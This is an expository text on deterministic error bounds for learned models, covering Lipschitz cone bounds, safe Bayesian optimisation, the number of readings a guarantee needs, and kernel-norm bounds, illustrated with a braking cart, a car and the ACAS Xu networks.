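# Deterministic uncertainty bounds for learned models in open contexts

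## What a deterministic bound promises and what it assumes

A learned model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to data. For example, a hospital linen cart has to brake before it hits anything. Its makers drive it at forty different speeds, brake, and measure how far it rolls. The forty pairs of speed and distance are the training data. An algorithm fits a curve to them, and the curve predicts a stopping distance for any speed, including untested speeds. The prediction can be wrong because each measured distance is slightly off, which is called measurement noise, and because the cart's actual stopping distance may differ from the curve between the tested speeds.

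A deterministic uncertainty bound is a limit on a model's error, or on its output, that holds in every case its assumptions cover. "At every speed up to 2 m/s, the prediction is within 10 cm of the true stopping distance" is such a limit, and a single exception refutes it. A probabilistic bound is a limit that may fail, with a stated maximum probability: "within 10 cm, with probability at least 99%". Write $f$ for the true function, $s$ for the learned model, $x$ for an input and $e(x)$ for the size of the limit at that input. The deterministic claim is

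$$|s(x) - f(x)| \le e(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the stated range,}$$

and the probabilistic claim is

$$\Pr\big[\,|s(x) - f(x)| \le e(x)\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance of failure. The attraction of the deterministic version for control engineers is practical. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, describe an envelope around the prediction outside which the true function cannot lie. Whoever designs the cart's brakes can add 10 cm to each prediction and stop worrying about the curve.

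### The worst case and the likely case

Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, construct a deterministic bound by searching over functions. In the simplest form, each reading is $y_i = f(x_i) + w_i$, where $f$ is the true function and $w_i$ is the noise. The search covers every function that is no more complex than an assumed maximum and could have produced the readings without any noise value exceeding an assumed limit. The bounds at a new input are the largest and smallest values that any of these functions takes there. If both assumptions hold, the true function is one of them, so its value at that input is certain to lie within the bounds, rather than likely to with some probability.

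Probabilistic bounds often have the same form, a prediction plus or minus a multiple of some measure of spread, but they rest on different assumptions about the noise. Lahr and colleagues point out that these bounds commonly assume that the noise averages out to zero and that large errors are very rare. Suppose the hook at the end of the tape is bent, so that every reading is 1 cm too long. Taking more readings does not remove this error, so a bound that relies on the errors averaging out is no longer justified. A deterministic bound with a noise limit of 2 cm still holds, provided the total error, including the hook's 1 cm, stays under 2 cm.

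The deterministic bound's weakness is that someone has to commit to the 2 cm noise limit. If the noise follows a bell curve, no finite limit holds, because a larger error will eventually occur. Choosing a generous limit to be safe makes $e(x)$ wide. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes a similar trade-off. Worst-case guarantees are strong, but they are hard to obtain for large systems and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about which inputs will occur. Participants also worried that overestimating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they become less safe.

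Machine learning researchers often sort uncertainty by its source, a distinction Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) introduce in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the words to the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for a dice game. The cart's stopping distance at 1.37 m/s is epistemically uncertain because nobody tried that speed, while the scatter of the tape readings is mostly aleatoric. The line between the two is not sharp, since the effect of the bent hook looks like part of the noise until someone inspects the tape. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the two terms have no precise definition, because they depend on what counts as knowledge. The distinction matters little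 for a deterministic bound, because an unknown function and an unknown noise value both enter the search as sets of possibilities, and no possibility gets more weight than another.

### Why data alone give no bound

It would be nice to drop the assumption about the function and let the data do all the work. A short argument shows that this cannot succeed, even with a perfect tape. Let $v_1, \dots, v_{40}$ be the recorded speeds and let $f$ be any function that passes through all forty readings. Now define

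$$g(v) = f(v) + c\,(v - v_1)^2 (v - v_2)^2 \cdots (v - v_{40})^2 .$$

At each recorded speed one of the factors is zero, so $g$ agrees with $f$ and fits the data just as well. At any other speed, the difference between them can be made as large as we like by choosing $c$, so the search over candidates has no largest value. Forty million readings would narrow the gaps between recorded speeds, but $g$ could still differ from $f$ by any amount inside each gap. Maddalena and colleagues say that without assumptions about the unknown function any guarantee is "clearly impossible".

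So a finite bound requires an assumption that rules out the tall bumps. One option is a limit on how fast the function can change (its Lipschitz constant), such as "the stopping distance grows by at most 10 cm for each extra 0.1 m/s". Another is a limit on the function norm, a single number for how complex the function is. Either limit makes the gap finite. Neither can be derived from the forty readings alone, because $f$ and $g$ fit them equally well and only one of the two functions may satisfy the limit.

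Statistical methods need an assumption too, though of another kind. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give a general form for any claim about unseen data. In simplified notation it reads

$$E_{\text{new}}(s) \le E_{\text{old}}(s) + d.$$

Here $E_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the learned model's average error on the data already seen, and $E_{\text{new}}(s)$ is its average error on the data still to come. The last term, $d$, measures how much the new data differ from the old. Raginsky and Recht derive inequalities of this form without probability, and use statistics only afterwards, to argue that $d$ is small. The usual approach starts by assuming that old and new data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Raginsky and Recht object that nobody can verify this assumption "even in principle".

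Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, more readily accept "no distribution shift", the assumption that data in use follow the same distribution as the data from design time, because a statistical test can show it to be false. The two positions are still close. A test can produce evidence of a shift, with some rate of false alarms, but passing it does not establish that no shift has happened or will happen tomorrow. The deterministic inequality has the same limitation, since the difference between today's data and tomorrow's is unknown until tomorrow.

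### Error, output and system

People use the word "bound" for at least three different things, and much confusion about guarantees for learned models comes from sliding between them.

- An **error bound** limits the gap between the learned model and the truth, $|s(x) - f(x)| \le e(x)$. Proving one takes an assumption about $f$, for the reason just given.
- An **output bound** limits what a trained model can return over a set of inputs: $s(x)$ lies in $Y$ for every $x$ in $X$. The truth $f$ does not appear. A trained neural network is a known formula, so a proof can proceed from the formula alone.
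- A **system bound** limits the behaviour of the whole machine with the model inside it, such as "the cart never touches an obstacle, from any permitted starting position". Proving one takes a description of the brakes, the sensors and the delays, and it has to hold over time.

A curve that returns 50 cm at every speed satisfies the output bound "between 0 and 150 cm" but is useless. An error bound of 10 cm does not prevent a collision if the brake command arrives one second late, because a cart moving at 1.5 m/s rolls another 1.5 m in that time. The different proofs can still be combined. If one proof shows that $s(x)$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and another shows that its error is at most $e$, then the two together show that the true value lies between $a - e$ and $b + e$.

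*Vancomycert* (2026) describes a network for a drug-delivery system, trained so that its outputs provably meet a formal specification. The developers aimed to show that such training is possible and did not evaluate how good the trained network was. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but the proof does not show whether the network's outputs are close to the best ones for a patient.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-studied example of the difference between proving a bound on a network's output and showing that a system is safe. Its original design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: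 turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing ("clear of conflict"). *Reluplex* (2017) reports proofs about these networks, including one that 42 of them never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within specified ranges of distance and speed. This proof bounds the networks' output but not their error, because a network could still advise a left turn where the lookup table advises a right turn. It also does not show that the aircraft will miss each other.

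Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the system bound. They put the networks into a loop with a model of the two aircraft and made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and an intruder that only flies straight. They then worked backwards, second by second, from all the states that count as a near collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation), to see whether any path led there from a safe distance. The search found one, usually within a minute, and the near collision happened again when they replayed it on the original networks. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system's advice turned it back into that path. The earlier proofs still hold because they concerned one evaluation of one network,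 while a flight consists of many evaluations in a row with an aircraft moving in between.

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations. For encounters in which the vertical gap was closing, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations and found an average of 0.07 near collisions per batch, so more than nine in ten batches must have had none. These results fit comfortably with the probabilistic claim that there is fewer than one near collision per million random encounters, but they disprove the deterministic claim that there are none. Which claim matters more depends on whether real encounters resemble the random ones.

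An engineer can sometimes turn a system bound into an output bound by writing the rest of the system into the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this type. The task is to prove, for every state in a bounded region, that a learned safety certificate respects the safety constraints and that a system starting inside the certified set stays inside it. The benchmark combines the certificate, the control policy and the equations of motion into a form that a verification program can treat as one network. The proof applies to the real machine only if the machine moves as those equations describe.

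### From a proof to the world

Li and colleagues give a compact way to write down what connects a proof to a real machine. They developed it for a survey of cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under software control. A configuration $u = (w, e, m, x)$ pairs a real system in its environment with the mathematical model and data that the designers worked from. (The letters $e$ and $x$ have new meanings from here on.) The relation is

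$$(m, x \models \hat G) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G),$$

where $\models$ reads "satisfies", $\wedge$ reads "and", and the arrow reads "implies".

| Symbol | Meaning | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | the real system | the cart, with its actual wheels and brakes |
| $e$ | the environment in use | the corridor on a given day |
| $m$ | the mathematical model | stopping distance as a function of speed alone, with limited slope |
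| $x$ | data and other products of design time | the forty readings and the fitted curve |
| $\hat G$ | abstract guarantee, a property of $m$ and $x$ | the curve is within 10 cm of every function that fits the model and the readings |
| $A$ | assumption, a condition linking all four | the tape was never off by more than 2 cm, and the cart brakes as it did on the test day |
| $G$ | operational guarantee, a property of $w$ in $e$ | the real cart stops within 10 cm of the predicted distance |

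Now suppose the curve predicts a stopping distance of 60 cm at 1.5 m/s. The controller starts to brake 75 cm before an obstacle, which leaves 5 cm to spare after the error bound. Then a cleaner mops the corridor, and the wet floor halves the braking force. Stopping distance is inversely proportional to braking force, so the cart now needs 120 cm and hits the obstacle. The proof contains no mistake. $\hat G$ is true, but $A$ is false, so the relation supports no conclusion about $G$.

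A guarantee can still hold when one of its assumptions is false. At 0.5 m/s the same cart needs about 7 cm to stop on a dry floor and 13 cm on a wet one, which is still within 10 cm of the prediction. A maker who tested only at low speed might see the guarantee hold on a wet floor and wrongly conclude that the proof covers wet floors.

Adding "the floor is dry" to $A$ is not enough, because a heavy load, worn wheels, a ramp, a strip of carpet and a spilled bowl of soup also change the stopping distance. A useful assumption has to be weaker than the guarantee it supports and still concrete enough to check. Assuming that the environment behaves reasonably would cover everything, but Li and colleagues excluded statements like that from their survey because no observation could show them to be false. Assuming that the cart always stops within 10 cm of the curve, whatever the floor is like, is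 testable, but it restates $G$, so the proof contributes nothing.

The list of conditions is probably finite for a cart on a fixed track in a locked laboratory, but it may not be for one in a public corridor. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, call such surroundings an open context. An open context has infinitely many features and possible interactions, so nobody can describe it completely, and it keeps changing, so new features can appear after the product is on sale. Writing about automated driving, they conclude from this definition that every statement about a system in an open context is really about a simplified model, and applies to the real system only under assumptions, many of them unstated. Engineers can therefore verify a system thoroughly against its specification and still find that it fails at the job they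 built it for.

In the notation of Li and colleagues, the problems in an open context arise from $A$ much more than from $\hat G$. The same mathematics yields $\hat G$ in the laboratory and in the corridor, but the noise limit, the limit on the function and the match between model and machine may be justifiable only in the laboratory. For any deterministic bound, we therefore need to ask which assumptions someone can justify for an isolated system, and which of those still hold when the system runs for years, works alongside other components and meets conditions that nobody listed.

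## Bounds from data when the rate of change is limited

The Lipschitz constant is easier to work with than the other limit that can make a bound finite. The resulting bound needs only simple arithmetic, and its proof is about two lines long.

Consider a car on a dry, level test track. A driver brakes hard from a chosen speed, and someone measures how far the car travels before it stops. The letter $x$ stands for an input again, here the speed. $f(x)$ is the true stopping distance, and $y_i$ is the reading from the test at speed $x_i$. The bound rests on two assumptions:

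- **Noise limit $E$.** Every reading is within $E$ of the truth: $|y_i - f(x_i)| \le E$.
- **Rate limit $L$.** For any two inputs, $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$, where $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between them (for speeds, just the difference).

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which the second condition holds. The argument also works with any larger $L$, so an upper bound on the constant is enough.

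Now pick a speed $x$ that nobody tested. For any reading,

$$f(x) \;\le\; f(x_i) + L\,\|x - x_i\| \;\le\; y_i + E + L\,\|x - x_i\|.$$

The first step uses the rate limit and the second uses the noise limit. The same steps with the signs reversed give $f(x) \ge y_i - E - L\,\|x - x_i\|$. On a graph of distance against speed, these limits form a wedge that widens on either side of the reading. With two inputs instead of one they form cones, hence the name "cone bound". The true function satisfies the inequalities for every reading at once, so we can take the lowest of the upper limits and the highest of the lower ones:

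$$\max_i \big(y_i - E - L\,\|x - x_i\|\big) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_i \big(y_i + E + L\,\|x - x_i\|\big).$$

Suppose the car needed 7.1 m to stop from 10 m/s and 14.0 m from 14 m/s. The tape measure is accurate to within 0.3 m, and the engineers are confident that the stopping distance grows by at most 3 m for each extra 1 m/s. What can they say about the stopping distance from 12 m/s, which is 2 m/s away from both tested speeds?

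| Reading | Lower limit at 12 m/s | Upper limit at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 m at 10 m/s | 7.1 − 0.3 − 6 = 0.8 m | 7.1 + 0.3 + 6 = 13.4 m |
| 14.0 m at 14 m/s | 14.0 − 0.3 − 6 = 7.7 m | 14.0 + 0.3 + 6 = 20.3 m |
| Both together | 7.7 m | 13.4 m |

The car in this example slows by 7 m/s every second, so its true stopping distance is $x^2/14$, or about 10.3 m at 12 m/s, which is inside the limits, as it has to be. The limits are conservative, meaning much wider than necessary. Most of the width comes from $L$. The engineers chose $L = 3$ because they did not know that the steepest rate this car reaches between the two tests is 2 m per m/s. With $L = 2$, the same readings give limits of 9.7 m to 11.4 m.

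### The narrowest limits the readings allow

Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, proved that no calculation can get narrower limits from the same readings and the same two assumptions. They work in system identification, where researchers build models of machines from recorded inputs and outputs. The usual approach is to choose a type of formula, such as a polynomial or a neural network, and adjust its coefficients until it fits. Milanese and Novara instead consider every function that fits the readings and both assumptions, as Lahr and colleagues do.

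The proof is short if we allow functions with kinks. Call the upper limit $u(x)$ and the lower limit $l(x)$, and suppose that at least one function fits the readings, so that $u$ is never below $l$. Each cone changes at a rate of at most $L$, and therefore so does $u$, which follows whichever cone is lowest. At a tested input, $u$ is at most $E$ above the reading. It is also at least as high as $l$, which is at most $E$ below the reading. So $u$ meets both assumptions and could itself be the true function, and the same goes for $l$. Any narrower limits would exclude a function that might be the truth. (Milanese and Novara assume a smooth function, which rules out the kinks in $u$, but smooth functions can come as close to $u$ as we like.)

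The single prediction at $x$ with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of $l(x)$ and $u(x)$, because the true value could be as low as $l(x)$ or as high as $u(x)$. That error is half the gap between the bounds. For the car at 12 m/s, the midpoint is 10.55 m, with an error of at most 2.85 m.

Readings can also refute the assumptions. Allowing for noise, the two true distances differ by at least 14.0 − 7.1 − 0.6 = 6.3 m over a change of 4 m/s, so $L$ cannot be below 1.575. With a smaller value, the upper limit would fall below the lower one. Milanese and Novara count assumptions as validated when at least one function fits the data, and they point out that future data may still refute them. This validation is weak, since $L = 1.6$ is consistent with both readings but gives a range at 12 m/s, 10.5 m to 10.6 m, that does not contain the true value.

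*Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (Calliess, 2017) extends the method to rate limits of the form $L\,\|x - x'\|^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, known as Hölder conditions. These cover functions such as the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero. Limits known beforehand can be added to the cones, for instance that a stopping distance is never negative. The noise can also be non-random, such as a steady sensor error or the rounding in a simulation. Calliess concedes that worst-case bounds may be more conservative than statistical ones but argues that they are more meaningful in control, where the data usually violate the standard statistical assumptions. A controller steers the machine using what it has learned so far, so its readings are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the cone bound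 holds however the inputs were chosen.

More readings narrow the limits. With a reading at every speed, the gap between them would be at most $2E$, and whether it shrinks further depends on the noise. A reading that is too high by almost $E$ raises the lower limit nearly to the truth, and one that is too low by almost $E$ brings the upper limit nearly down to it. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, prove that the midpoint converges to the true function as the readings become dense, provided that the noise values are independent and sometimes come arbitrarily close to both ends of their range. Unlike the limits themselves, this convergence is a probabilistic guarantee. The bent hook on the linen cart's tape adds 1 cm to every reading, under a noise limit of 2 cm. If the hook is the only source of error, the limits settle at 1 cm below the truth and 3 cm above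 it. They stay valid, but the midpoint is 1 cm too high however many readings we take.

### Trying new settings without ever trying an unsafe one

The lower half of the cone bound is enough to make one kind of experiment safe. Suppose an engineer tunes a controller by trying settings on a real machine, and a bad setting could wreck the machine. Let $f(x)$ be the machine's performance with setting $x$, and let $h$ be the lowest safe value. The engineer wants to find a setting with high performance without ever trying one where $f(x) < h$.

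A popular algorithm for this task, SafeOpt, fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it both to pick promising settings and to judge which ones are safe, with high probability. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, separate the two jobs. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), still uses the statistical model to pick settings, but judges safety from $L$ and $E$ alone. It starts from a set $S_0$ of settings that the engineer already knows to be safe. After a trial at $x_t$ with reading $y_t$, it adds every setting $x$ for which

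$$y_t - E - L\,\|x - x_t\| \;\ge\; h.$$

The proof that LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting goes by induction. Every setting in $S_0$ is safe by assumption. Suppose that every setting in the set so far is safe, and take a newly added $x$. Then

$$f(x) \;\ge\; y_t - E - L\,\|x - x_t\| \;\ge\; h,$$

where the first inequality is the lower cone limit and the second is the condition for adding $x$. So the enlarged set contains only safe settings, and the algorithm never tries anything outside it.

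Fiedler and colleagues stress that the guarantee is deterministic. A poor statistical model can waste trials but cannot lead to an unsafe one, so the engineer can adjust the model during a run. The proof also works under weaker assumptions than those stated. The noise limit can differ between settings and change over time, and any known limit on how far performance can drop over a given distance can replace $L\,\|x - x_t\|$.

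To apply the rule to the car, suppose a barrier stands 20 m from the braking point and the testers want to know the highest speed from which the car stops in time. Here "performance" is the distance left between the stopped car and the barrier, and $h = 0$. The test at 14 m/s left 6.0 m, so every speed up to 14 + (6.0 − 0.3)/3 = 15.9 m/s is safe. A test at 15.9 m/s might then show a stopping distance of 18.1 m, which leaves 1.9 m and extends the safe range by about 0.5 m/s, to 16.4 m/s. Each further test extends the range by less, and if the readings are accurate, the search stalls near 16.6 m/s, slightly below the true limit of 16.7 m/s.

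Stalling a little early does little harm in this case. In general, nobody has proved that LoSBO finds the best setting it could safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some pathological functions, although they encountered none in their experiments.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest taking $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and mention ongoing work on a tracking controller for cars. They also note that LoSBO picks from a finite list of settings, usually a grid, which becomes unmanageable with even a moderate number of parameters to tune. They propose a variant that keeps the safety rule but searches without a grid. The number of readings required for a guarantee grows in much the same way, and changing the algorithm doesn't help with that.

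### How many readings a guarantee takes

Let $f$ have $d$ inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible input points fill a unit cube. The distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so $L$ limits how much $f$ can change when all $d$ inputs move at once, each by up to a given amount. Ignoring noise for now, how many readings are needed to guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the cube?

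A reading at distance $r$ puts the upper and lower limits at most $2Lr$ apart, so the midpoint is off by at most $Lr$. It is therefore enough for every point to have a reading within $\varepsilon/L$ of it. The points within that distance of a reading form a small cube with side $2\varepsilon/L$. About $L/2\varepsilon$ of these small cubes fit along each edge of the unit cube (rounded up to a whole number), so a grid of

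$$\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

readings, one at the centre of each small cube, does the job. With $L = 1$ the numbers are as follows.

| Number of inputs | Readings for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Readings for $\varepsilon = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | about $10^{26}$ |

A million readings take almost two years at one per minute, and $10^{20}$ readings take about 3,200 years at a billion per second.

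Models commonly have several inputs, especially models of machines with memory. Milanese and Novara tested their method on a water heater, using temperatures and voltages recorded every three seconds. Even for this very simple machine, their function takes four inputs to predict the next temperature: the two latest temperatures and two earlier voltages.

Noise increases the guaranteed error, which can be as large as $E + Lr$ at distance $r$ from a reading. No number of readings can therefore guarantee an error below $E$ in advance, and the number needed to guarantee an error $\varepsilon$ above $E$ becomes $(L/(2(\varepsilon - E)))^d$. For the car, a guaranteed error of 1 m at every speed up to 20 m/s requires 43 tests, spaced about 0.47 m/s apart. Halving the error to 0.5 m requires 150. If load, slope and brake temperature also vary, are scaled to the same range as speed, and $L = 3$ still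 covers a change in all four inputs at once, guaranteeing an error of 1 m requires about 3.4 million tests.

The argument so far shows only that a grid is sufficient. But even a better arrangement of points or a better formula could not manage with far fewer points. To see why, suppose an adversary supplies the readings, answers zero every time, and chooses the function only at the end. The function must respect the rate limit and agree with every reading already given.

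Suppose the engineer stops after $n$ readings, with $n < (L/2\varepsilon)^d$. The small cubes around the readings have a total volume of $n\,(2\varepsilon/L)^d$, which is less than 1, so they cannot fill the unit cube. Some point $z$ is therefore farther than $\varepsilon/L$ from every reading. Now define

$$f_+(x) = L \times (\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest reading}), \qquad f_-(x) = -f_+(x).$$

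Both functions are zero at every reading and neither changes faster than $L$, so the adversary can choose either. At $z$, the first is above $\varepsilon$ and the second is below $-\varepsilon$, so any prediction the engineer makes there is off by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of them.

*Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of how well finite data can determine a function, calls $f_+$ a fooling function. It traces the result for one input, including the optimality of evenly spaced readings, to work by Sukharev in the late 1970s. *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) uses the same adversary to show that the smaller task of finding a point where the function is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value also takes $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ readings in the worst case.

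Choosing each point in light of the earlier answers does not reduce the number of readings needed against this adversary. The adversary always answers zero, so we could work out beforehand every point the method will pick, and the volume argument applies to that list of points like any other. Picking points at random does not restore the guarantee either, because the draws still produce a list and the adversary chooses the function afterwards. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2020) set out this strategy in general form, for any method that uses earlier answers and randomness. The adversary finds two functions that fit all the answers and have no acceptable output in common.

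Real readings are often more informative than zeros. If two noise-free readings of a one-input function differ by as much as $L$ allows, the upper and lower limits meet and the function between them must be a straight line. An adaptive method can skip that stretch and take its readings elsewhere. A search for the maximum can also skip any region where the upper limit is below the highest reading so far. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) analyses searches of this kind that must certify the accuracy of their answer, and bounds the number of readings they need for the particular function instead of the worst one. Adaptive methods are therefore well worth using, but nobody can guarantee beforehand that the function will be an easy one, so a number of readings that is certain to suffice has to cover the worst case.

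### What brings the number down

The count is so large because a rate limit allows a separate bump in each small cube, and every cube has to be checked. Only an assumption that rules out most of those bumps can reduce the count.

Assuming extra smoothness can reduce the number of readings needed, and the assumption is often reasonable because physical quantities usually vary smoothly. If the first $s$ derivatives of $f$ are bounded, the achievable error shrinks like $n^{-s/d}$ instead of $n^{-1/d}$, according to Krieg and Ullrich. Ignoring constants, $s = 2$ reduces the number of readings to roughly its square root, which is a large reduction but still exponential in $d$. The constants matter too. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) shows that for any fixed number of derivatives, all bounded by 1, the number of readings grows even faster than exponentially in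 $d$.

Even infinitely smooth functions may need exponentially many readings, according to a result that Krieg and Ullrich describe for functions whose values and derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of at most 1 for these functions. Guaranteeing a smaller error takes at least $2^{d/2}$ readings when the number of inputs $d$ is even, which is about a thousand for 20 inputs and $10^{15}$ for 100. The proof constructs another fooling function. It groups the inputs into pairs, adds up each pair, and multiplies together any selection of the sums. This gives $2^{d/2}$ possible products, which can be mixed in any proportions. With fewer readings than products, some mixture is zero at every reading without being zero everywhere, because the proportions have to satisfy fewer linear equations than there are proportions to choose. A different limit,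 on a weighted sum of all the derivatives of each order instead of on each derivative separately, does remove the exponential growth, so Krieg and Ullrich warn against concluding that smoothness never helps. In practice, an engineer probably couldn't tell which of the two limits a real machine obeys.

Monotonicity, the assumption that the output never falls when an input rises, helps in a more limited way. For the car at 10.5 m/s, the cones alone give a range of 5.3 m to 8.9 m. If stopping distance never falls as speed rises, it must be at least 7.1 − 0.3 = 6.8 m, which removes almost half of that range. With many inputs, the exponential growth remains, though from a smaller base, because the adversary can add small bumps to a steady upward slope without making the function fall anywhere. But monotonicity is very useful when only an upper or lower limit is needed. If stopping distance rises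 with speed, load and downhill slope, a single test with all three at their highest values gives an upper limit for every milder combination.

An additive function is a sum of functions of one input each, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. With 20 inputs, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ as before, an additive function needs only about 200 readings instead of $10^{20}$. We hold all the inputs at a base point, then vary one at a time and take ten evenly spaced readings along each axis. If $L_i$ is the rate limit for input $i$, the error in the $i$-th part is at most $0.05\,L_i$. In the distance used here, the $L_i$ of an additive function add up to $L$, so the total error is at most 0.05. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* shows that products of one-input functions can also avoid the exponential growth.

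Fewer readings are also enough when only a few inputs matter much. Suppose three of the 20 inputs have rate limits of 0.32 each, and the limits of the other 17 add up to 0.04. Keeping those 17 at the middle of their ranges adds an error of at most 0.02. A grid with 16 values for each of the three important inputs adds at most 0.03, so 4,096 readings keep the total error to at most 0.05. Krieg and Ullrich list many similar results, in which additive structure or a steady decline in the importance of the inputs keeps the number of readings manageable. Some of these results, however, limit a kind of average error over the cube, which can be small even when the error is large at a few points.

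A good model of the physics lowers $L$. Milanese and Novara suggest fitting an approximate model by any method and then applying the cone bound to the difference between the truth and the model. An engineer who expects the car to lose about 7 m/s every second could take $x^2/14$ as the model and assume that the difference changes by at most 0.2 m per m/s. With the same two readings, the stopping distance at 12 m/s is then between 9.6 m and 10.9 m, compared with 7.7 m to 13.4 m without the model. The benefit grows with the number of inputs. In the 20-input problem, a model that reduces $L$ from 1 to 0.2 cuts the number of readings needed from $10^{20}$ to $2^{20}$, or about a million.

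Some engineers need only an average, such as the mean stopping distance over all conditions, and random sampling avoids the problem for them. For a function with values between −1 and 1, the average of 10,000 random readings typically misses the true mean by no more than 0.01, however many inputs the function has. This error estimate is probabilistic. Deterministic methods can need exponentially many readings in the number of inputs even for the mean, and *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) covers smooth functions.

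An extra assumption can reduce the number of readings needed, but the omitted readings are often the ones that could have shown the assumption to be false. For example, brakes may work well when they are cold and the car is heavy, or when they are hot and the car is empty, but fade badly when they are hot and the car is heavy. Tests that vary one input at a time, starting from cold brakes and an empty car, would never include that last combination, so an additive function would fit all 200 readings perfectly.

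## Bounds for kernel methods

The other way to make a bound finite is to limit the function's norm, which measures its overall complexity, whereas a rate limit restricts only its maximum steepness. The norm depends on a kernel, so we explain kernels first.

### Kernels and the function norm

A kernel is a formula $k(x, x')$ for how similar two inputs are. Suppose a surveyor measures the height of the ground along a straight track, in metres above or below a fixed level. Ground 10 m from a measured point is probably at about the same height, while ground 5 km away could be at almost any height. The squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, expresses this as

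$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x - x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as inputs get further apart, at a rate set by the length scale $\ell$. With $\ell = 1$ km, the kernel is 0.61 at a distance of 1 km and 0.000004 at 5 km.

If we fix one of the two inputs, the kernel becomes a bell-shaped bump centred on that input. Adding up bumps with positive or negative weights gives new functions, $g(x) = \sum_i a_i\,k(x_i, x)$. These sums and their limits make up the kernel's function space, known as its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm of a sum follows from its weights:

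$$\|g\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, k(x_i, x_j).$$

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Ground that is 1 m above the fixed level at one point and 1 m below it 1 km away has a norm of at least 2.25. If the same drop happens within 100 m, the norm is at least 20. With this kernel, the norm also limits height, so a function of norm 2 stays between −2 and 2.

The space excludes some ordinary functions. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) recalls earlier proofs that the space of the squared-exponential kernel contains no polynomials except zero, so it excludes even non-zero constants. Flat ground at a height of 1 m is therefore outside the space, as is the car's stopping distance, $x^2/14$. Maddalena and colleagues respond to such concerns by noting that functions in the space can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. However,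 the norms of the approximations to a function outside the space grow without limit as they get closer to it, so no finite norm bound covers that function exactly.

### The bound with exact readings

Suppose first that the readings contain no errors. Many functions in the space pass through all of them, and the prediction $s$ is the one with the smallest norm. It is a weighted sum of the readings, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$, whose weights depend only on the kernel and the positions of the inputs. Maddalena and colleagues assume that the true function $f$ is in the space and that its norm is at most a known number $\Gamma$. They then prove that

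$$|s(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; P(x)\,\sqrt{\Gamma^2 - \|s\|^2}, \qquad P(x)^2 = k(x,x) - \sum_i w_i(x)\,k(x_i, x).$$

The power function $P(x)$ measures how poorly the recorded inputs cover $x$, and it is zero at those inputs. The square root measures how much complexity $f$ can have beyond what is needed to fit the readings.

The proof imagines one more exact reading, taken at $x$. The smallest-norm function through the old readings and the new one has squared norm

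$$\|s\|^2 + \frac{(s(x) - f(x))^2}{P(x)^2}.$$

So the norm grows only if the new reading differs from the prediction. Since $f$ also passes through all these points, its squared norm is at least this large. By assumption, it is also at most $\Gamma^2$, and rearranging gives the bound.

The same formula shows that the interval is as narrow as the assumptions allow. For any value inside it, the smallest-norm function through the readings and that value has a norm of at most $\Gamma$, so it could be the true function. Additional exact readings therefore never widen the interval, because they can only rule out candidate functions.

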